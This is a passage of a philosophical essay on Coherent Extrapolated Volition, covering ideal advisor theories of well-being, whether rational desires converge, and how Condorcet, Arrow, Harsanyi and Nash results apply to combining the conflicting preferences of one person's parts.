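Kulveit and Hadshar think CEV at least aims at the right problem, but they regard it as a list of desired properties that nobody has yet turned into training objectives and code. Anyone who tried would have to decide questions that Yudkowsky's short definition leaves open, such as whether Huck learns about slavery before or after he gives up his sympathy for Jim.

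## An adviser who has lived every possible life

Fred, Huck and Dai's mathematician all had conflicting motives before anyone extrapolated them. Extrapolation could also divide a woman whose desires agree today. Depending on what she learned and in what order, she could end up wanting different lives. Each of these possible later selves would know more than she does now and have some claim to speak for her.

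Moral philosophers also came to this problem, because many of them hoped to define what is good for a person as what she would want if fully informed.

### What a fully informed self would want for you

The simplest theory of this kind is that whatever a person desires is good for her. It fails when the desire rests on a mistake, as Fred's request for box A did. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), therefore counted only desires that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Peter Railton (1986) argued that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and reasoned without error. David Lewis, in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), argued that values are what we would desire to desire if we imagined them as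 fully as possible. Lewis's version resembles Frankfurt's endorsement, except that the person endorses a desire after learning what satisfying it would be like.

Loeb (1995) says that full-information accounts combine the intuition that a person's good must have some link to what could motivate her with the intuition that her informed motives are better than her uninformed ones. The accounts have a problem if informing her breaks that link.

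On Railton's account, the informed self gives advice rather than setting an example. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, even though her fully informed self would not bother because she already knows. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) describes a man who wants only pleasure and freedom from pain. An apple would give him more pleasure in the long run than a chocolate, but he can resist the chocolate only by causing himself pain. His ideal self would eat the apple. As an adviser, however, the ideal self has to count the man's pain, and if the pain is bad enough, he will not advise him to eat the apple.

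Yudkowsky's proposal prompted a similar exchange. The blog post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes a forager who wants to kill a lot of game but might have become a vegetarian mathematician in other circumstances, and concludes that there is nothing the forager "really" wants. A commenter replied that the extrapolated forager would advise the present one on what to want, much as people recommend films they have no wish to see again. This explains how advisers can recommend things they don't want for themselves, but the mathematician and a better-informed hunter might still give the forager different advice.

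### Too many advisers

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) set out his argument in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* and asked whether it also applies to "personal CEV", the extrapolated volition of one individual.

Sobel claims that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can make a person unable to live another without bias. Suppose one possible life is that of an Amish woman who doesn't know what the world outside her community offers. An adviser who has already been a film director in Los Angeles cannot find out what her life is like by joining her community, because not knowing about the alternatives is part of that life.

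If the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, each life affects how she experiences the next. After the farm, she might find Los Angeles liberating. If she started in Los Angeles, she might find the farm restful or confining. Her verdict could then depend on the order, and nothing about the present woman determines which order is right. Her volition would not be unique, for the same reason that the woman whose reflection pushed her away from 6 hours could end up with 12 hours alone or none.

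Sobel thinks the most plausible way round this is amnesia. The adviser lives a life, forgets it, lives the next one fresh, and recovers all her memories at the end. But she then judges the farm as someone who also remembers Los Angeles and a thousand other places. Suddenly recalling a life from that viewpoint may be so unlike living it that she cannot judge it properly. She might also go mad. Stipulating that she stays sane may not help, since perhaps nobody similar enough to the original woman to speak for her could bear the process.

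Even a sane adviser keeps changing. The fully informed woman may disagree with her fully informed self a year later, which Sobel calls the problem of "too many voices". Muehlhauser and Williamson consider the obvious answers. Choosing one moment seems arbitrary, while combining the moments requires some way to compare the strength of different selves' preferences. Anyone who expects all the selves to agree has to argue for it.

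Sobel's last worry is that the adviser may be so used to a richer life that she thinks the original woman would be better off dead. She might view that woman's life as we would view our own after severe brain damage. Death may sometimes be best for a person, but here the adviser would be reacting to the contrast between the two lives, and the original woman's life might still be good.

Sobel thinks the general problem is that these accounts remove limitations that help shape our capacity to value things as we do (quoted in Murphy 1999).

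### Rosati's two arguments

Rosati (1995) calls these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts and says they try to lift us out of our limited perspectives into a bird's-eye view. Norlin's (1995) review of her article describes two lines of attack.

She argues first that the adviser may become so different from the person she advises that her advice no longer matters to that person. For example, the adviser to a woman who freely points out her friends' faults needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them. But if the woman has no empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order black bottom pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would like her to.

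Rosati then argues that no single adviser could judge between all possible lives. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy to imagine, because eating licorice does not give anyone new tastes. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is different, because the choice is partly about which sensibilities to cultivate and which to suppress. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own left to prefer one of them.

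Norlin replies that Rosati has shown that such an adviser is puzzling, but not that she is impossible. He also points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to an adviser who knows everything about the options. If "full information" meant everything the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account. This is a reasonable retreat, but it means giving up the hope that information alone will settle the matter. A woman who has practised sympathy can come to know things that an obtuse woman can't, so what a person can know depends on the life she has already begun.

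Rosati also objects that the account identifies a person with her current motivational system, even though her ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with it. In a 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers that such ideals are part of the system. That seems right, but then the system also includes the conflict, so the adviser still faces the question that Frankfurt and Watson dispute, which is which side represents the person.

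### What the replies give up

Many defenders reply that the adviser need not be perfect. The writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs Sobel's argument and finds that it depends on the premise that the judge of lives must never err. He rejects this because one can construct cases in which any moral system might err. He also reports a thesis in which Stephen Campbell proposes that the adviser compare lives in pairs and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as we do with ice cream flavors. A commenter on the same post went further and said that if some informed selves recommend life A and others life B, the two lives may be incomparable. A good definition of "bald" leaves some cases undecided, and a definition of a person's good could do the same. These replies seem to me too easy only when the person needs help choosing between A and B, which is exactly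 where the selves disagree.

Muehlhauser and Williamson defend personal CEV in a similar way. They say CEV only has to estimate what people value well enough to serve as a starting point, whereas a definition of value has to be right in every case. They then suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting some of them vote and trade as a parliament. No member has to live every life, so none needs amnesia, and voting and trading provide a way to combine their views.

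Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that no member of the parliament can compare her life with all the others. They also concede that if most possible lives would drive the person insane, choosing members at random might produce "a vote by the mad", that the worry about being better off dead probably still applies, and that accurate simulations might themselves be beings who matter morally. A commenter under *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV* asked why a parliament should settle comparisons within one person when people do not accept it as a final answer between persons. These problems don't undermine Muehlhauser and Williamson's main claim, which is only that the force of Sobel's objections depends on the extrapolation procedure. But in proposing a parliament, they accept that the person has become several people and look for a way to govern them.

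If CEV is only an estimate, there must also be something it estimates. The philosopher David Enoch (2005) observed that it makes sense to put fresh batteries in a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, every reading would be correct. Likewise, one parliament can be more accurate than another only if there is a fact about what the woman wants that does not depend on either parliament.

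In the discussion of the same article, Yudkowsky doubted that the right verdict on a life is the one a person would give after living it. If he were a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he did not want his volition to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. He preferred to have his current values judge the possible experiences, including the experience of having new desires satisfied. The same values would then judge every life, so the order of the lives would not matter. But the obtuse woman's current values may be the wrong ones for judging a sympathetic life, and Yudkowsky admitted that his approach shifts Sobel's difficulty to the problem of how the judge can care about future selves without simply adopting their urges. He also had no good idea how such a judge could have values about conscious experiences without being conscious itself.

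He was more confident about the adviser who recommends death. People typically feel losses 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains, and he suspected the adviser was making this mistake by seeing the original person's life as a loss compared with her own. Judging options as gains and losses can produce inconsistent preferences, so extrapolation would have to replace that way of judging anyway. The adviser could then see that modest improvements would delight the original person. Another commenter thought the sensible advice would be to raise the person to the adviser's level. This is better than death, but it assumes the person would want to become the adviser.

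### Whether rational desires converge

If all fully rational advisers had the same desires, it would not matter which one a person consulted. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that there are reasons for action only if the desires of all fully rational agents would converge, and that we have grounds for some confidence that they would. For Smith, a fully rational agent has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, deliberates correctly, does not suffer from depression or apathy, and seeks a coherent and justified set of desires. He does not require the agent to reach any particular conclusion, since that requirement would make convergence trivial.

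Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, doubts both of Smith's claims. One problem is that knowing more is unlikely to give everyone the same tastes, such as a preference for chocolate over vanilla. Smith has a good answer, which is to treat a person's tastes as part of their circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree with a wine drinker that anyone who preferred wine would have a reason to visit a good wine bar.

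Sobel replies that this works only for preferences people treat as tastes. He borrows the distinction between tastes and ideals from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, so his dislike is a taste. He also opposes cruelty, and because he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be, his opposition is an ideal. Some people treat dressing fashionably as an ideal, while others treat it as a taste. For full convergence, rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are ideals and also share the same ideals. Rosati's example depends on the same distinction. If sympathy is a taste, a woman can choose the obtuse life and enjoy it, but if it is an ideal, she will reject that life however pleasant it would be once she stopped caring.

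Smith's evidence for convergence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement, even in disputes that once looked hopeless. Sobel answers that much of this agreement came from factual mistakes, religious authority, shared moral vocabulary, or arguments addressed to people in no position to object. Smith would need cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. The blog post *Convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) argues that we have as much reason to expect convergence in coherent desires as in beliefs about what is true a priori (knowable by reflection alone). But beliefs can converge on the truth, and it is not obvious what would play that role for desires, which weakens the comparison.

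Sobel also finds it hard to believe that reasons depend on convergence. If they did, and rational agents disagreed, nobody would have a reason to avoid pain or choose the ice cream they like.

Thirty years after the book, Smith conceded that his argument for convergence had failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who examine each other's premises and reject them for reasons they each find satisfactory. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, and their desires differ accordingly. Smith could say that one of them reasoned from bad premises only if he already knew which desires ideal reasoners share, which is what he was trying to prove.

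Smith now argues from what it takes to be a good agent. An agent may sabotage himself if what he now wants for the future conflicts with what he will want later. An ideal agent would therefore want to preserve his future ability to learn and to get what he wants, and to avoid interfering with it. Smith extends both desires to other agents, so that every ideal agent wants everyone to have these abilities and wants not to interfere with them. Even if this is right, the convergence is limited, because all of a woman's possible selves might agree not to sabotage one another and still disagree about whether she should live on the farm.

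Personal CEV requires less convergence than Smith originally claimed, because his claim covered every possible agent and personal CEV covers only one woman's possible selves. Those selves share a childhood and a temperament, so they may well agree more than strangers would. But Shinger and Shcanlon could also be two of her possible selves who read different books first.

### Combining first or extrapolating first

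In *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, Stuart Armstrong argues that agreement gets harder as extrapolation goes further. A fundamentalist Christian, a strong Marxist and an extreme libertarian may all be polite to their neighbors, or all be rude, and we can predict little about this from their ideologies. We can predict more about how they vote and give to charity, and most about how they would redesign the universe if they could. Armstrong thinks each one's paradise would almost always be hell for the others. He expects the clause "were more the people we wished we were" to draw mainly on these grand ideals, so he would first combine what people want now and then extrapolate the result.

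Yudkowsky replied that the procedure should model what a fundamentalist would choose if he expected the same things to happen as the AI does, rather than tell him that God does not exist and then model him shouting at the AI. This would mostly remove the grand ideals, except where they apply to concrete situations people would live in. Yudkowsky said that he had not formulated this explicitly in 2004 and was still unsure how to balance people's verbal decisions against their urges. Another commenter favored extrapolating first, arguing that cooperation has increased through history and that further thought should make compromise easier. Someone objected that CEV is an algorithm and does not continue historical trends.

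Arbital describes CEV as extrapolating people first and then looking for agreement. The choice of which to do first also arises with the parts of one person. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move to the coast or stay where she is. One part of her wants to move because it believes an old friend lives there, and another wants to move just because it likes the sea. In fact the friend has left, and once the first part knows this, it would much rather stay.

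| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before part 1 learns the truth | A by 3 | A by 2 | A by 5 |
| After part 1 learns the truth | B by 4 | A by 2 | B by 2 |

If she combines the parts' desires first, she moves, with 5 points in favor, but if she informs the parts first, she stays, with 4 − 2 = 2 points in favor. Telling her the truth after combining helps only if she has kept a record of how she got the total, because "moving by 5" includes nothing about the friend that she could correct. If the record shows that part 1's 3 points depend on the friend living there, and what part 1 would want otherwise, she can replace those points and get staying by 2 in either order.

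A different example supports Armstrong's view. Suppose that after long reflection one part of the woman would want to live as a hermit and the other as a political organizer, and each would despise any mixture. Today both would happily accept quiet mornings and busy evenings. Combining first gives her a life that both parts like, while extrapolating first leads to deadlock.

The mistake about the friend falls under "knew more", while the hermit and the organizer come from "were more the people we wished we were". So we could try to correct each part's factual mistakes, then combine the parts, and then let the combined person grow. This order works for a fact like where a friend lives, but if Rosati is right, it fails for a fact like what a sympathetic life is like, because an obtuse woman could learn that only by growing into someone else.

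## Circular pizza preferences and parts that vote

The woman deciding whether to move to the coast could add up her two parts' desires because each desire came with a number. Often a part has only a ranking. It would rather stay than go, but nobody can tell by how much. Voting is the obvious way to combine rankings, but even if each part's preferences are consistent, the vote can give the whole person inconsistent ones.

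Arbital gives the example of a diner who prefers onion to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. If he would pay a cent for each improvement, he could trade mushroom for pineapple, pineapple for onion, and onion for mushroom, and end up three cents poorer with the slice he started with. No utility function fits these choices, because onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher one than mushroom, and mushroom a higher one than onion. In Yudkowsky's terms, the diner's preferences contain muddle.

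### Three consistent parts

Suppose the diner has three parts, each with an ordinary ranking.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | Onion | Pineapple | Mushroom |
| Part 2 | Pineapple | Mushroom | Onion |
| Part 3 | Mushroom | Onion | Pineapple |

Parts 1 and 3 prefer onion to pineapple, parts 1 and 2 prefer pineapple to mushroom, and parts 2 and 3 prefer mushroom to onion. If the majority decides, the diner's preferences go in a circle, even though no individual part's preferences do. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in 1785.

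If the parts vote on two toppings and then vote between the winner and the third, the third topping always wins. For example, onion beats pineapple and then loses to mushroom. Whoever chooses the order of the votes can therefore choose the topping.

The diner might not have three parts, since one taster whose attention shifts would make the same choices as three voting parts. Arbital notes that experimenters can choose three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. The diner might choose onion over pineapple because pineapple is sweet, pineapple over mushroom because mushrooms are slimy, and mushroom over onion because onion stays on the breath.

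### Choosing a marriage partner

The mathematician Kenneth May argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that people's preferences tend to go in circles when they judge by several criteria, and that utility theory therefore cannot describe many economic choices even approximately.

In his experiment, 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. Partner x was very intelligent, plain and well off. Partner y was intelligent, very good looking and poor. Partner z was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. The students saw the pairs at different times, with random letters as labels, and could not declare a tie. The partners rank x, y, z by intelligence, y, z, x by looks, and z, x, y by money. This is the diner's pattern again, so a student who always chose the partner better on two of the three criteria would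 choose in a circle, with x over y, y over z, and z over x.

Seventeen of the 62 students had circular preferences, all in the direction that this rule predicts. The group's majority preferences were also circular: x beat y by 39 votes to 23, y beat z by 57 to 5, and z beat x by 33 to 29.

Careless answers would probably have produced some circular preferences in the opposite direction. But the students could also have been changing their minds. Imagine a student who cares only about intelligence on some days, only about looks on others and only about money on the rest, all equally often. Her ranking is consistent on any given day. If she answers each question on a random day, she chooses x over y with probability 2/3, and likewise y over z and z over x. Her answers therefore form a circle in the predicted direction with probability 8/27, or about 30%, and in the opposite direction with probability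 1/27. So a mind whose parts take turns can give much the same answers as one whose parts vote.

*Risky decision making* criticizes claims of circular preferences because the data could come from a mixture of consistent preferences or from errors in answering. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsidered the data from a well-known 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky and from more than 20 other studies, and found no unambiguous evidence that individuals have circular preferences.

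Asking people the same question repeatedly helps distinguish stable circular preferences from preferences that change. Wang, He and He (*Transitive mate preferences*, 2021) asked people to choose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners for short-term and long-term relationships. They compared four models that rule out circular preferences with four that allow them. The models that rule them out fitted better overall, and individual participants rarely showed circular preferences.

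Specially designed options may still produce circular preferences. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries around a mathematical paradox. Suppose one lottery pays $2, $4 or $9 with equal chances, a second pays $1, $6 or $8, and a third pays $3, $5 or $7. The first pays more than the second in 5 of the 9 possible combinations of prizes, and the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, equally often. Someone who always chose the lottery more likely to pay more would therefore make circular choices. Butler and Pogrebna report such choices even after allowing for noisy but consistent preferences.

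Stable circular preferences are probably rarer than May believed. That matters less for extrapolation than for economics, because someone whose parts take turns choosing also lacks a settled ranking, and an extrapolation procedure still needs a rule for handling the three rankings.

### Arrow's theorem

A different voting method might avoid the circle. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any method of combining rankings could meet a few modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains the five in modern use. Applied to the parts of one mind, they are:

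- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any rankings the parts might have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if every part prefers onion to pineapple, so does the whole person.
- Nondictatorship: no part is so powerful that the whole person shares all its preferences whatever the other parts want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the person's ranking of onion against pineapple depends only on how each part ranks those two toppings, and not on where any part puts mushroom.

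Arrow proved that if there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting, for example, sometimes fails to produce a ranking.

The diner's three parts can illustrate the main step of a proof. Suppose that parts 1 and 2 always get their way when they agree. They both prefer pineapple to mushroom, so the diner does too. Only part 2 prefers pineapple to onion. If the diner shares that preference, part 2 has overruled both other parts. If not, the diner ranks onion at least as high as pineapple. Since he ranks pineapple above mushroom, he must also rank onion above mushroom. Only part 1 has that preference, so in this case part 1 has overruled both other parts.

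Independence means that whichever part won must win again whenever the parts disagree about that pair in the same way. Similar steps show that it also decides every other pair, which makes it a dictator. With more parts, the argument repeatedly narrows the winning group until only one part is left.

### Whether the conditions suit one person

The economist Ian Steedman and the mathematician Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to individuals in a 1986 chapter, "Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker". Goethe's Faust complains that two souls live in his breast. *Faustian Agents* (Vienneau 2010) explains that someone who ranks outcomes along several dimensions with no common measure will in general have no overall ranking, but can still have one or more best choices from each menu. Krause calls a person's method of using these rankings to choose their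 "character".

Two people with the same three tastes could then have different characters, if one followed the majority and the other always put health first. This idea is attractive for extrapolation because the procedure could look for a person's own rule rather than supply one. But if the diner's own rule is to follow the majority, that rule makes his preferences circular.

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in the 1980s that unrestricted domain is inappropriate for one person's conflicting values. A voter might have ranked the same candidates differently, but a ranking of May's three partners by wealth could not have been different unless their wealth had been. A rule for combining his students' criteria therefore doesn't need to cover other rankings by wealth. This argument is convincing when the parts are criteria. If they are more like P.S.'s hemispheres, each of which might have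 wanted a different job from the one it did, the condition is reasonable.

Some later theorems drop unrestricted domain and consider only the rankings the parts actually have. They replace independence with neutrality, which requires the same pattern of preferences to give the same result for every pair of options. Neutrality is hard to accept within one mind. Suppose two parts of a man want dessert, a cautious part objects, and he goes with the majority and eats it. If the same two parts later want to drive home drunk and the cautious part objects again, neutrality requires him to go with the majority again and drive.

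Some conflicts don't produce the rankings that make majorities go in circles. Suppose a woman's parts want her to spend 2, 6 and 12 hours a week alone, and each part likes a figure less the further it is from its favorite. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, preferences of this shape always give a majority ranking with the middle voter's favorite on top, so she would spend 6 hours alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this shape, and longer thought might do the same for the parts of a mind. This gives some hope for extrapolation, but it wouldn't help the diner unless he came to see his toppings as points on a scale, such as from mild to strong.

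The demand for a ranking can also be questioned. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow was expecting a society to have a property that belongs to individuals. This objection is less convincing for a divided mind, because we do expect individuals to have a ranking, and the waiter's trick shows what happens to someone who doesn't. A weaker demand is that strict preferences never go in a circle, while indifference need not carry over from pair to pair. Allan Gibbard showed that this demand, combined with Arrow's other conditions, gives power to a group whose members each have a veto. Some minds may work similarly. Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes "protectors", parts that form after a bad experience and override ordinary planning to prevent anything similar.

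Nondictatorship seems essential in politics but less obviously right for one person. Watson thinks the squash player's urge to smash his opponent's face deserves no weight against the player's values, so Watson might welcome a mind in which values always prevailed. Letting one part always prevail would help the diner only if one of his three parts had the kind of authority that values have, and a taste for onion has no such authority.

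Independence may be the easiest condition to give up. Under the Borda count, an option gets more points the higher a part ranks it. If first, second and third place earn 3, 2 and 1 points, the diner's three toppings tie at 6. If part 2 then moved mushroom from second place to last, onion would beat pineapple 7 to 6, even though no part had changed how it ranks those two against each other.

One defense of independence is that voters have more reason to lie under rules without it, for instance by putting a rival's favorite last. This matters less for an AI that could read the parts' desires directly. The change in part 2's ranking also seems relevant to the choice between onion and pineapple. Pineapple used to be two places above onion and is now only one, which is weak evidence that part 2 cares less about the difference. A measure of how much each part cares would be better evidence.

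### Adding up strengths of desire

In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2011), imagined an AI that had extrapolated many people and found that their beliefs converged better than their preferences. Arrow's theorem would then rule out any reasonable way to combine their preferences if these were only rankings. Muehlhauser proposed that CEV could escape the theorem by using preferences with strengths, such as "A is 2.3 times better than B". He thought neuroscience had found such strengths in the brain, with neuron firings per second as a natural unit.

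Arrow saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless those strengths can also be compared between people. For a divided mind, the procedure therefore has to take into account whether part 1 cares more about the pizza than part 2 does, as well as how much more part 1 likes onion than pineapple.

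A commenter on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) suggested that a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi was more relevant than Arrow's. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, the utility of the whole must be a weighted sum of the utilities of its parts. He assumes that each part has consistent preferences among lotteries as well as among sure outcomes, so its utilities can show how strongly it prefers one topping to another. If part 1 gives onion 10, pineapple 8 and mushroom 0, it is indifferent between a sure pineapple pizza and a lottery with an 80% chance of onion and a 20% chance of mushroom. He also assumes that the whole has such preferences, that the whole and its parts all use the same probabilities, and that if all the parts are indifferent between two lotteries, the whole is too.

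By the assumption about indifference, the whole's utility can depend only on the parts' utilities. Now toss a coin between two outcomes. Each part values the toss at the average of its utilities for the two outcomes, and the whole values the toss at the average of its own. The whole's utility at the midpoint between two lists of parts' utilities is therefore the average of its utilities at the two lists. The same holds for every other probability. Only a function with no curves in it behaves like this, so it has the form

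W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + c,

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the parts' utilities, the w's are their weights, and c is a constant that affects no choice. If the whole also prefers anything that some part prefers and no part opposes, all the weights can be positive.

Suppose the diner's parts have these utilities:

| | Onion | Pineapple | Mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Part 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
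| Part 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum with equal weights | 13 | 18 | 14 |
| Sum with part 3 counted double | 16 | 18 | 24 |

The parts rank the toppings as before, but his preferences are no longer circular. With equal weights, he wants pineapple most. If part 3 counts double, he wants mushroom most. Harsanyi's theorem requires a weighted sum but doesn't set the weights, so it gives no reason to prefer either answer. Doubling all of part 3's numbers leaves its choices unchanged, even between lotteries, so 6, 0 and 20 describe part 3 just as well as 3, 0 and 10.

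It also assumes that the whole is consistent, which the diner is not. It describes what his extrapolated preferences would look like if they were consistent and respected what his parts agreed on, but it gives no reason to think that extrapolation would give them either property. Some also doubt that a consistent whole is always desirable. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin between two people with equal claims seems fairer than favoring one of them, whereas a sum rates the two options as equally good. The objection also applies to parts that are agents, but it is hard to see how it could apply to a part that is only a craving, such as one for mushrooms, because a craving does not seem to be something anyone could treat unfairly.

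Firing rates might supply the weights. Dai replied to Muehlhauser that even if a brain represents its preferences on a particular scale, it would be morally indefensible to combine people's preferences on that scale. Another commenter pointed out that someone could rewire himself to multiply all his utilities by 100. His own decisions would stay the same, but he would have a hundred times as much influence on the group. Muehlhauser told Dai that he didn't know how to solve this problem and that his post was only about Arrow's theorem.

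These objections concern different people, but Scott Alexander's comment on the post raises a problem even within a single brain, where comparing strengths might seem more natural. He worried that Muehlhauser was measuring something closer to wanting, while CEV needs something closer to approving. The neurons of Frankfurt's unwilling addict might fire much faster for the drug than for refusing it, and adding up their rates would identify the craving as his volition.

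In Sotala's account, the brain already weights the bids of its subsystems, in something like a calculation of expected utility. But evolution and culture set these weights to promote genetic fitness on average, and experience adjusts them. His example is Eric, who grew up in a home where disagreeing was unsafe. A protector made him agree to everything, and as an adult he has no time left for himself. Another protector keeps him away from people who might ask for something, and a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. The wish to please weighs heavily in Eric's decisions because of a danger that has passed. If he understood this, the weight would probably fall, so the weights need to be extrapolated as well as the desires.

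The table uses a simpler method, in which each part's best topping gets 10 and its worst gets 0. This method counts a mild taste as heavily as a moral conviction, though it looks neutral. For a vegetarian choosing between mushroom and pepperoni, a part that slightly prefers the flavor of pepperoni would exactly cancel a part that thinks eating animals is wrong. Other proposals let the parts negotiate the weights or derive the weights from the parts' views of one another.

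### Helping the diner anyway

Arbital treats the diner mainly as someone who needs help with a pizza. A helper would be no use if it refused to deal with him because he has no utility function, brought him green peppers, its own favorite, when he likes all three other toppings better, or gave a vegetarian pepperoni because it would taste best to him. The article suggests four better options: give the diner the topping he would pick if offered all three at once, give him the one he would enjoy most, let him choose while making sure the pizza isn't poisoned, or work out what he would ask for after learning that his preferences are circular.

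His pick from all three toppings at once is a decision, but it may not tell us much about his volition. If he picks onion, he would still swap it for mushroom if offered. In the version with three voting parts, each topping gets one vote, so something other than their rankings has to break the tie, perhaps the order of the menu.

Enjoyment would give a stable answer if someone could measure it, but it doesn't decide what a person wants. The article rejects pepperoni for the vegetarian even though he would enjoy it most. At most, enjoyment can break a tie between options he doesn't object to.

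Only the suggestion to tell him about the circle is extrapolation in the usual sense, since it concerns what he would want if he knew more. People who discover that their choices are circular often want to correct them, and the diner can do so by reversing one of his three choices. Reversing his preference for mushroom over onion gives the ranking onion, pineapple, mushroom. Reversing onion over pineapple gives pineapple, mushroom, onion, and reversing pineapple over mushroom gives mushroom, onion, pineapple. These are the rankings of parts 1, 2 and 3, so the smallest correction to his preferences leaves him with one part's entire ranking.

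Once he has adopted any of these rankings, further thought about consistency gives him no reason to leave it, so he has three possible equilibria and needs something else to choose between them. If his taste for pineapple grew stronger whenever he thought about food, that might be enough, and extrapolation would then define his volition. But a helper who explained the problem by talking about onions first might get a different answer from one who began with mushrooms. If the answer varies wildly with the explanation, the muddle in his preferences has become spread in his extrapolated ones. Arbital's advice is then to fall back on one of the other three suggestions, which replaces the missing volition with a decision, a measure of pleasure or a policy of not interfering.

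Arbital's general rule is also not to interfere where volitions fail to cohere. Applied to the parts of the diner's mind, this means acting on what they all prefer, such as a pizza without poison, and leaving the topping to him. The resulting volition is incomplete because it includes no preference among the toppings, but it seems more faithful to him than a full ranking that depends on how someone explained his mistake.

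The Arbital article says that if people's volitions don't cohere on anything, the designer has probably chosen a silly way to construe them and should think again. That is sensible if the procedure fails to find even that people want to avoid being eaten by paperclip maximizers. But a designer who keeps revising the procedure until it finds agreement can't treat that agreement as a discovery. A note in the article makes a similar point, that after a dozen attempts to define CEV, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

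Leaving the diner alone does him little harm, since he gets a decent pizza whichever topping he ends up with. One of May's students with the same pattern of preferences, and real partners to choose from, would have more to lose. If she always left a partner for one she preferred, she would marry z if she met x and y first, but x if she met y and z first. A helper who refused to interfere would let the order in which she met them determine whom she married.

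## Parts that bargain over a shared life

Adding up the diner's desires required weights for his parts, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply any. Bargaining theory starts instead from what each part would get if the parts failed to agree.

Suppose a man has ten free hours a week. One part of him wants to spend them working and another wants to rest, and each part values every extra hour equally. If the work part gets x hours, its utility is x and the rest part's is 10 − x. With equal weights, the two utilities always add up to 10, so every division is equally good by this measure. With even slightly unequal weights, the weighted sum is highest when the part with more weight gets all ten hours. Most people would expect a sensible compromise to give each part some of the time.

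### Nash's solution

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash described a bargain by the utilities that the parties could reach by agreeing, including by agreeing on lotteries, and by the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they don't agree. He then proposed four conditions that the outcome should satisfy.

The outcome should be efficient, so that neither party could get more without the other getting less. If the parties are in the same position, they should get the same. Changing the zero point or the unit of a party's utility should not change which outcome they choose. And if some options are removed, but the chosen outcome and the disagreement point remain, the parties should still choose that outcome.

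Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. It maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point:

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

Suppose the man wastes all ten hours on his phone if his parts can't agree. The disagreement point is then (0, 0), and the product a(10 − a) is highest at a = 5, so each part gets 5 hours.

Now suppose the work part can keep him at his desk for 4 hours whatever happens, perhaps by making him anxious, while the rest part can't secure anything. The product becomes (a − 4)(10 − a), which is largest when a = 7, so the work part gets 7 hours and the rest part gets 3.

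The conditions give this answer even without the formula. Since the zero point doesn't matter, we can count the work part's hours from 4. That leaves 6 hours to divide between two parts in the same position, so each gets 3, and the work part has 7 in total. In this example, each hour a part can secure on its own adds half an hour to its share in the agreement.

Nash's rule also removes one of the diner's problems. When he added up the parts' numbers, doubling all of part 3's changed his best topping from pineapple to mushroom. Under Nash's rule, the same change doubles the product for every pizza, so the best one stays the same. That pizza is about 60% pineapple and 40% mushroom, assuming that the parts would otherwise go hungry, which each rates at 0, and that half a pizza of any topping is worth half as much as a whole one.

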